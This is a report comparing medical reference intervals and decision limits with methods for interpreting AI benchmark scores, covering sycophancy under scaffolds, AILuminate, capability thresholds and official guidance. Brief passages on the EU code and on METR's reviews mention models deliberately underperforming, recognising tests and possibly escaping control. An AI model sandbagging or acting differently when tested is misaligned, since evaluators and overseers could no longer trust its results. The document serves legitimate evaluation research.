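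Medicine has the same problem with some nutrients. NiaHealth's *Determining Reference Intervals and Clinical Decision Limits*, a guide from a health-testing company, notes that many people in the reference population for vitamin D or vitamin B12 may be deficient. The lower limit of the interval will then be too low, and a deficient patient can get a normal result. Similarly, health risks are lowest at a body mass index between 18.5 and 25, but most North American adults are above 25, and a person with an index of 30 would be within the population's interval.

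Laboratories can reduce this problem by excluding unhealthy people, if they can identify them without using the test itself. Cho and colleagues, for example, excluded people with kidney disease from their hormone study based on their diagnosis rather than their hormone level. An AI tester who excluded the most sycophantic models based on their sycophancy scores would be choosing the interval's limits directly. The tester would need separate evidence of good behaviour, such as independent reviews of real conversations.

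The alternative to a reference interval is a decision limit. NiaHealth prefers decision limits wherever good evidence links a result to later illness. AI developers can do something similar for dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state which scores would indicate that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. The strongest thresholds give high confidence that a model has ("rule in") or lacks ("rule out") a worrying level of capability.

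A range of typical scores is still useful alongside a decision limit. If the limit for sycophancy required models to resist 80% of the time, every model with a usable score in Gringras's experiment would fail by a wide margin. That would suggest a problem with how the industry trains models rather than with any one model, just as widespread vitamin D deficiency suggests a problem with diet or sunlight.

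### Subgroups of models

Medical laboratories often divide a reference population by age and sex. AI testers could divide models by size, built-in reasoning or open weights, but none of these closely matches age or sex.

Size is the most natural way to group models, since larger models usually do better. But each size group would also need a date, and would have to be updated, because developers keep improving small models. With the best prompts in the study by Aali and colleagues, Qwen3 4B scored slightly higher on three benchmarks than Llama 3.3 70B, which is about 18 times larger but eight months older.

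Users can often change the reasoning setting, so reasoning is usually part of the configuration rather than the model. Models that always reason could form a subgroup. o3 Mini, the only such model that Aali and colleagues tested, gained the least from better prompts, but one model is too few to show that reasoning was the cause.

The two open models in the same study gained the most, but they also had the lowest starting scores, which may explain the larger gains better than their open weights do. Open and closed models may also differ in safety. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models fared worst on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has safety reports on 78 models and labels each one as open or closed, so readers can check for such differences.

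A real difference would still not justify a separate safety interval for open models. Doctors diagnose anaemia below 130 g/L of haemoglobin in men and 120 g/L in women who are not pregnant, because a level that is low for a man can be healthy for a woman. There is no similar reason to accept an open model helping with crimes more often, and a separate safety interval would count that worse behaviour as normal. A developer could, however, use a separate capability interval to check whether a small open model works as well as others of its kind.

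Subgroups also make the shortage of models worse. Dividing models by size (large or small), whether they are reasoning models, and whether their weights are open would produce eight groups, which would need 960 models at 120 each. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models were tested across all of its safety and security benchmarks.

### AILuminate's reference models

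AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, is the closest existing example of using a reference population. It grades chatbots partly by comparing them with other models. It sends each chatbot prompts that invite harmful answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. A group of specialised AI models then marks each answer as acceptable or not.

To set the reference for the *AILuminate* benchmark, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems among those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). The reference rate is the higher of their two rates of unacceptable answers. MLCommons divides a chatbot's own rate by the reference rate to get its grade. The last column of the table shows the grades if the reference rate were 2%.

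| Grade | Rate of unacceptable answers | With a reference of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less, whatever the reference | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 1–3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 3–6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 6% or more |

insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) gave the French release a new version number, but MLCommons still called the safety benchmark v1.0 in mid-2026, with the same grade boundaries. No system had earned an Excellent in that version, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test of how well safeguards resist deliberate attacks.

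MLCommons uses two reference models, which are far too few for a reference interval, and it chooses them because they are the best of their kind, not because they are typical. It also sets grade boundaries at round multiples of the reference rate rather than at percentiles of a population. The reference works more like a standard sample that a laboratory tests alongside a patient's sample. Because both models have open weights, testers can keep copies and run them again later, which they can't do with a closed model once its maker withdraws it.

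Running the reference through the same test also reduces the effect of scoring errors. AILuminate's markers tend to count acceptable answers as unacceptable, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters less because it affects the reference too. But the errors don't cancel completely. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers and 1% of the reference's are truly unacceptable, which would earn the chatbot a grade of Fair. If scoring errors added 2 percentage points to both, the rates would be 4% and 3%, and the chatbot's grade would be Good.

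The relative grades will also change as models improve. If the reference rate fell from 2% to 1%, a chatbot with a rate of 2.5% would drop from Good to Fair without behaving any worse. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and see this as a way to raise standards. But the method guarantees that at least two small open models earn a Good or better, however many harmful answers they give, so a relative grade can't show whether the standard is high enough. Only the Excellent grade works like a decision limit, because its limit is fixed.

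AILuminate lists bare models separately from systems with added safeguards, such as an output filter, but grades both on the same scale. That suits a safety test, because a harmful answer does the same damage whether or not the system that gave it has a filter. MLCommons notes that some models appear in both lists and advises readers to use the grade for the configuration they plan to run.

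## Standards in use and the alternatives to separate intervals

AILuminate compares each chatbot with a reference model run on the same test, so it doesn't need a table of normal ranges. Medicine also has ways to avoid needing a separate range for each method. The table lists five ways to handle differences between methods, each with a clinical example and the nearest equivalent in AI testing.

| Approach | Clinical example | AI equivalent |
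|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | Blood pressure and troponin | Testing each configuration |
| One standard procedure | HbA1c, a marker of blood sugar | The OLMES standard and shared software |
| Conversion to a common scale | Thermometers that estimate the temperature of another site | The Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Decision limits | The HbA1c cut-off for diabetes | Capability thresholds in company safety policies |
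| Averaging over methods | 24-hour blood pressure | Testing with many prompts |

### Separate limits for blood pressure and troponin

Many people have higher blood pressure in a clinic than at home, partly because the visit makes them nervous. Doctors therefore use lower limits for home readings and for portable ambulatory monitors, which take a reading every 20 to 30 minutes for a day. The 2017 guideline from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association treats the pressures (in mmHg) in each row below as equivalent.

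| Clinic | Home | Ambulatory, daytime | Ambulatory, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120/80 | 120/80 | 120/80 | 115/75 |
| 130/80 | 130/80 | 130/80 | 125/75 |
| 140/90 | 135/85 | 135/85 | 130/80 |
| 160/100 | 145/90 | 145/90 | 145/90 |

The gap between clinic and home blood pressure grows from zero at a clinic reading of 120 mmHg to 15 mmHg at a clinic reading of 160, so subtracting a fixed number from every clinic reading would be wrong. Separate limits avoid this problem because doctors can set each one independently.

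To set the ambulatory limits, researchers followed several thousand people for about ten years and looked for the ambulatory pressure that carried the same risk of heart disease and stroke as 140/90 in the clinic. Each method therefore has its own decision limits. AI testers can't yet do the same, because nobody has comparable records of how much harm followed from models with different scores.

Even with separate limits for each setting, some people have high readings in the clinic and normal ones elsewhere, which doctors call white-coat hypertension. Others have the reverse, called masked hypertension. Doctors treat these disagreements as diagnoses, since masked hypertension carries a higher risk than normal pressure. AI testers could likewise report a large gap between two configurations as a finding about the model. Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy under map-reduce could be reported this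 way, because its direct-access score didn't show the problem.

Troponin is a heart-muscle protein that leaks into the blood when the heart is damaged, as in a heart attack. Laboratories set its upper limit at the 99th percentile of healthy people, and each manufacturer's test has its own limit. The limit is about 14 ng/L for Roche's test for troponin T. For troponin I, a related protein, it is about 18 ng/L for a Beckman Coulter test, 26 for one from Abbott and 45 for one from Siemens. A result of 20 ng/L would be abnormal on the first two tests and normal on the other two.

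Results from different troponin I tests can't be reliably converted because the tests' antibodies attach to different parts of the protein, and the mixture of protein fragments in the blood varies between patients. Separate limits are practical because only a few tests are widely used and they change slowly. Laboratory specialists recommend sampling at least 300 healthy men and 300 healthy women to set the limits for each test, but thousands of hospitals can then use those limits.

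### Three recommendations for testing configurations

Gringras proposes three requirements for testing AI models before release:

- Developers should report every safety benchmark in both multiple-choice and free-text form.
- They should test any model intended for use as an agent with at least one scaffold that breaks up the task, such as map-reduce, as well as through direct access.
- Auditors of agent systems should measure how many safety-critical instructions reach the last model calls in the chain, instead of assuming that they all do.

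Gringras rates the cost of the scaffold test as medium and the others as low. The last requirement addresses a fault that may not show up in ordinary scores. Current interfaces have a single slot for standing instructions, so safety rules and directions for the scaffold have to share it. In all ten cases of a small trial with GPT-5.2, a restrictive benchmark prompt in that slot stopped one scaffold from working.

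Gringras also suggests scoring agent tests twice, first counting unreadable answers as unsafe and then leaving them out. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Opus 4.6 lost 14.7 points under map-reduce by the first method and 10.7 by the second. More than a quarter of the apparent loss therefore depends on how the tester treats answers the software couldn't read.

Gringras calls scores in a single format "uninterpretable", which is too strong. On MMLU, the gap between formats was nearly the same for every model, so a reader could still compare models that took the same version. The claim fits sycophancy scores much better. Gringras may also understate the effort that paired formats take by calling it "low", since someone has to rewrite the questions and check the judge.

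Testing two formats, each with direct access and with one scaffold, would meet the first two requirements with only four configurations. But one scaffold can't represent the rest, since even two versions of map-reduce gave very different results. None of the three requirements involves a reference interval, so they would show how much a model's score changes between configurations but not whether that change is unusual for similar models.

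### The cost of 120 configurations

Setting a separate reference interval for every configuration quickly increases the amount of testing required. For example, five prompts, four scaffolds, three effort levels and two access routes make 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 configurations, before testers vary the scorer, the tools or the date.

One model would have to give about 314,000 answers to run once through the 2,617 questions of Gringras's main experiment in every configuration. Setting a reference interval for each configuration, with the usual minimum of 120 reference models, would require about 38 million answers, which is 600 times the number of runs in the experiment.

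Long tasks cost far more. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that price, ten runs in each of 120 configurations would cost about $200,000 for one model. Even if all 120 intervals were correct, an ordinary model would fall outside about six of them by chance.

Testers could avoid most of this work if the effects of the method choices were additive. Eleven numbers would then describe all 120 averages: one starting average, four adjustments for the other prompts, three for the other scaffolds, two for the other effort levels and one for the other access route. Allowing every pair of choices to interact raises the total to 46. Statisticians have long used designs that test a chosen fraction of the combinations to estimate such effects.

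Effects on safety scores are unlikely to simply add together, because no one could have predicted the effect of map-reduce from Gringras's format results. Even a correct set of 46 numbers would describe only the average model, and the sycophancy results vary too much between models for an average to be enough.

A developer can more safely reduce the number of baselines by testing only the configurations that people will use. A company with one chat product and one coding product might need two baselines instead of 120. Someone would still have to update them whenever the company changed a product.

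### One standard procedure

HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose attached to it. It reflects a person's average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. In 1993 a large American trial showed that lowering HbA1c reduced the complications of type 1 diabetes. But doctors couldn't reliably apply the trial's targets, because other laboratories used methods that gave different results for the same blood.

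The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program, which started in 1996, aligned the results of other methods with those of the method used in the trial. A manufacturer measures 40 blood samples that a reference laboratory has also measured, and earns certification if at least 36 of its results are within 5% of the laboratory's. Doctors can then use the same limits whichever certified method their laboratory uses.

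An international group later developed a more specific reference method, which gave lower numbers. The two systems differ so consistently that a straight line converts one into the other:

HbA1c in % = 0.0915 × HbA1c in mmol/mol + 2.15

A result of 48 mmol/mol is therefore about 6.5%. Many countries changed units without anyone having to repeat the original trial.

Standardisation took years of work by manufacturers and reference laboratories, who still have to check the methods. It was possible because the methods were measuring nearly the same thing and differed mostly in calibration. Standardisation doesn't make the results reliable for every patient, because anaemia can change how long red blood cells live and some inherited forms of haemoglobin interfere with certain tests. Doctors measure these patients' glucose instead.

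AI standards specify the test procedure itself because AI testing has no equivalent of a blood sample with an agreed value. A reference laboratory can determine a sample's HbA1c, and each test method can then be adjusted to match it. Benchmarks for sycophancy can't be adjusted this way because nobody can determine a model's true level of sycophancy.

The software used to run a benchmark can change which model scores higher. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, compared different programs for running the multiple-choice test MMLU. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% in HELM and 48.8% in another widely used program. Falcon 40B, a model from Abu Dhabi, scored 57.1% and 52.7%. LLaMA led by 6.6 points in HELM and trailed by 3.9 in the other program, although both programs used the same questions. Part of the difference was that one program looked for the letter the model would write,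 while the other compared the probabilities of whole answers.

OLMES, a standard that Gu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, removes this kind of variation for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It sets the prompt wording, the five worked examples before each question and the calculation that turns the model's probabilities into an answer. Shared software such as Inspect, from the UK's AISI, makes it easier for teams to run the same test. But teams can still choose different settings, so using Inspect doesn't by itself make their scores comparable.

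The main objection to a fixed prompt is that it may favour some models, as the standard prompt favoured o3 Mini over Claude 3.7 Sonnet on medical calculations. Whoever chooses the prompt then influences the size of a model's lead. Developers can also train their models to do well on a known format, which raises the score without improving performance elsewhere.

OLMES partly deals with the objection by testing each model in two formats and keeping the higher score. In one, the model chooses from lettered options. In the other, the software measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer. Small models often choose the wrong letter even when they can identify the right answer by its text, so using only the lettered format would understate their ability. Keeping the higher score suits capability tests but not safety tests, because people might use the model in the format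 where it behaves worse.

A standard procedure is best for comparing models on one agreed task. It takes much less work than establishing 120 baselines, but developers can't use it to predict how a model will behave in a product with different prompts and tools.

### Conversion to a common scale

Some thermometers measure the temperature at one body site and display an estimate for another. A forehead thermometer, for example, might display an estimate of the temperature in the mouth. The international standard ISO 80601-2-56 calls this "adjusted mode". In "direct mode", the thermometer displays the temperature of the site it measures.

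Under ISO 80601-2-56, the manufacturer of an adjusted-mode thermometer must name the body site that the displayed temperature refers to and test the device on people. The test compares the device with a reference thermometer to find the average difference, the limits of agreement and how closely repeated readings match.

Adjusted readings are convenient because a nurse can judge them against a familiar range. However, the display looks equally precise for everyone, even though the difference between readings at the two sites varies from person to person. A nurse who doesn't know that a reading has been adjusted may also correct it again. Conversion is reliable only if readings at the two sites have a steady relationship, which the manufacturer has to establish by testing many people at both.

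The Epoch Capabilities Index does something similar for AI benchmarks. Epoch AI gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. It then assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, a model with a capability of 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. A steeper slope separates models of similar capability more sharply.

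A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published scores at once. Models don't all need to take the same tests. If one model shares a benchmark with a second, and the second shares another benchmark with a third, the fit can place all three on one scale. Epoch AI set the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Testers could extend this method by treating each configuration as a separate benchmark. Chain-of-thought prompting would then make a test easier and reduce its slope, which would explain why weak models gain more than strong ones. Each configuration's difficulty and slope would be enough to convert scores, and testers wouldn't have to run the reference models on every version.

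But the formula has no term for a model that does unusually well on one benchmark. Because every curve rises with capability, the formula predicts the same ranking on every test and treats any exception as error. No choice of difficulty and slope could reproduce the sycophancy results, where Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 with direct access and lost to it under map-reduce.

Capability scores contain such patterns too. In 2025, Epoch AI looked for the largest pattern left after accounting for general capability and found one that distinguished Claude models, which were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at mathematics and interpreting images. A single index still summarizes overall capability well, since scores on most benchmarks rise together, but it can't show which of two similar models is better at a particular job.

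A common scale can also help identify unusual scores. If a model's other results predict 75% on a benchmark and it scores 50%, the tester should look for a fault or a real weakness. The tester would need to know how far scores usually fall from the curve, but could learn this from models of many ages and sizes, which avoids much of the difficulty of finding 120 comparable models.

### Decision limits

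Doctors diagnose diabetes at an HbA1c of 6.5% or more, usually after a second test confirms the result. An international committee recommended this cutoff in 2009, partly because data from about 28,000 people showed that eye damage typical of diabetes became more common around that level. A person at 6.0% is above the usual range for healthy adults but doesn't have diabetes by this test.

The cut-off depends on the earlier standardisation. A certified method may differ from the reference laboratory by up to 5% on most samples, so a true value of 6.5% could be reported as about 6.2% to 6.8%. Before 1996 the uncertainty would have been much larger, and under a single limit some people would have been diagnosed at one hospital but not at another.

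AI companies' safety policies contain similar limits, usually called capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company must add safeguards or take some other step. Companies often define these thresholds as abilities, such as automating AI research, rather than as benchmark scores. This keeps the thresholds from becoming outdated when models master a benchmark, but the company then has to judge whether test results and other evidence show that a model has the ability.

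Two reviews by METR show how much such judgements depend on the methods behind them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

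Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A reassuring result from a test that often misses problems is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the assessment never raises a false alarm. A reassuring result reduces that chance to about 1% if the assessment detects 95% of dangerous models, but only to 13% if it detects 40%.

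Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would affect many of its behavioural results at once.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But it disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold, judging it plausible that the models had already crossed it. The August report had also updated the threshold for automated AI research, so a reader comparing it with earlier reports has to check which version applied.

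According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

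Earlier assessments had more basic problems. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

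A test must also be hard enough to reach the threshold. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because the tasks weren't hard enough. METR concluded from the trend and other information that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra considers companies' current claims too imprecise to verify and wants investigators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions. If Cotra is right about the methods, agreeing on a threshold will achieve little until evaluators agree on how to measure the risk.

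The main drawback of a decision limit is that it requires research connecting scores with harm. Diabetes researchers could count cases of eye damage, but evaluators studying a catastrophe that has never happened have to rely on expert judgement, simulated tasks and much smaller incidents.

### Averaging over many methods

An ambulatory blood-pressure monitor takes readings while a person works, rests and sleeps, and the doctor uses their average. The average is better than a single clinic reading because no one moment has much influence on it. The spread of the readings is also useful, because blood pressure normally falls at night and a person whose pressure stays high may be at greater risk even if the 24-hour average looks acceptable.

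AI testers can do the same with prompts. In a 2024 study of reworded instructions, Mizrahi and colleagues recommended testing with many prompts and choosing a summary score that suits the purpose. The highest score is useful to a developer who will tune the prompt for one product. The average better predicts how a model will do when many people write their own instructions. The difference between the two scores shows how much performance a user could lose by using an ordinary prompt instead of the best one.

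Testing every prompt on every question would take a lot of computation. PromptEval, which Polo and colleagues developed in 2024, tests a sample of the combinations and uses a statistical model to estimate the rest. On MMLU, it estimated the spread of scores across 100 prompts with about as many model runs as testing two prompts in full.

In NIST AI 800-3, CAISI recommends a related approach, a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each question together. The document distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy", which is its expected accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents.

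CAISI tried this method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). In many cases, it gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than common techniques. It can also divide the variation in results among its sources and identify unusually difficult questions. Testers could add terms for the prompt, the scaffold and the interaction between model and scaffold. They could then use the interaction term to check directly whether a correction or a separate interval could work.

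A small share of the variance in results can still include a loss that matters to users. Gringras found that scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variance in safety results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The scaffold share is so small because each result is a single answer, either safe or unsafe, and answers differ for many reasons. With about 74% of answers safe, their variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The differences between the four configurations, including the 7.3-point loss under map-reduce, have a variance of only about 0.0009, which is about half a percent of the total.

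Averaging works if the methods are interchangeable examples of what users might do, such as different wordings of one request. It is less useful when each method is a separate product. For example, an average of Opus 4.6's sycophancy scores with direct access and with map-reduce would not describe its behavior under either method. An average can also hide a rare but serious failure, so a safety tester should report the worst result alongside it.

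### What official guidance asks for

In the United States, the main guidance on benchmark testing is NIST AI 800-2, a draft released in January 2026 by CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and mainly intended for technical staff at organisations that test AI. They cover choosing a suitable benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. AI 800-3 adds statistical methods but doesn't set limits for normal scores.

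According to Gringras, neither AI 800-2 nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to test safety in paired formats or with scaffolds. Gringras wants NIST to add at least the paired formats. The AI Act does require high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", and a system might appear to meet that standard in one format but not in another.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further on elicitation. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. It asks developers to:

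- elicit capabilities at least as well as realistic misusers could, and guard against deliberate underperformance by the model;
- give the model tools and scaffolds that match its expected use;
- make sure that results are valid and that others could reproduce them;
- describe the evaluations and results in a report to the EU's AI Office, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

The code also lets a developer do less testing on a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a fully assessed earlier model. One of several conditions is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. This compares the new model with a single reference model, so it doesn't show what is usual among models. The comparison is also less reliable when the two models are tested in different configurations, since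 a lower score might come from a weaker scaffold.

NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July 2026. The document covers neither the interpretation of results nor tests of agents (NAAIMES, 2026). NAAIMES says many of the practices also apply to agent tests, and it refers readers to other guidance on scaffolds and reliability.

None of these documents recommends that evaluators publish a reference interval, either for a whole benchmark or for each method. They mainly cover how to run and describe a test well, which an evaluator would have to do before building an interval. Many researchers don't yet record even basic details. Gringras cites an audit of 4,766 academic papers on language-model evaluation, of which only 18.4% gave an explicit test date.
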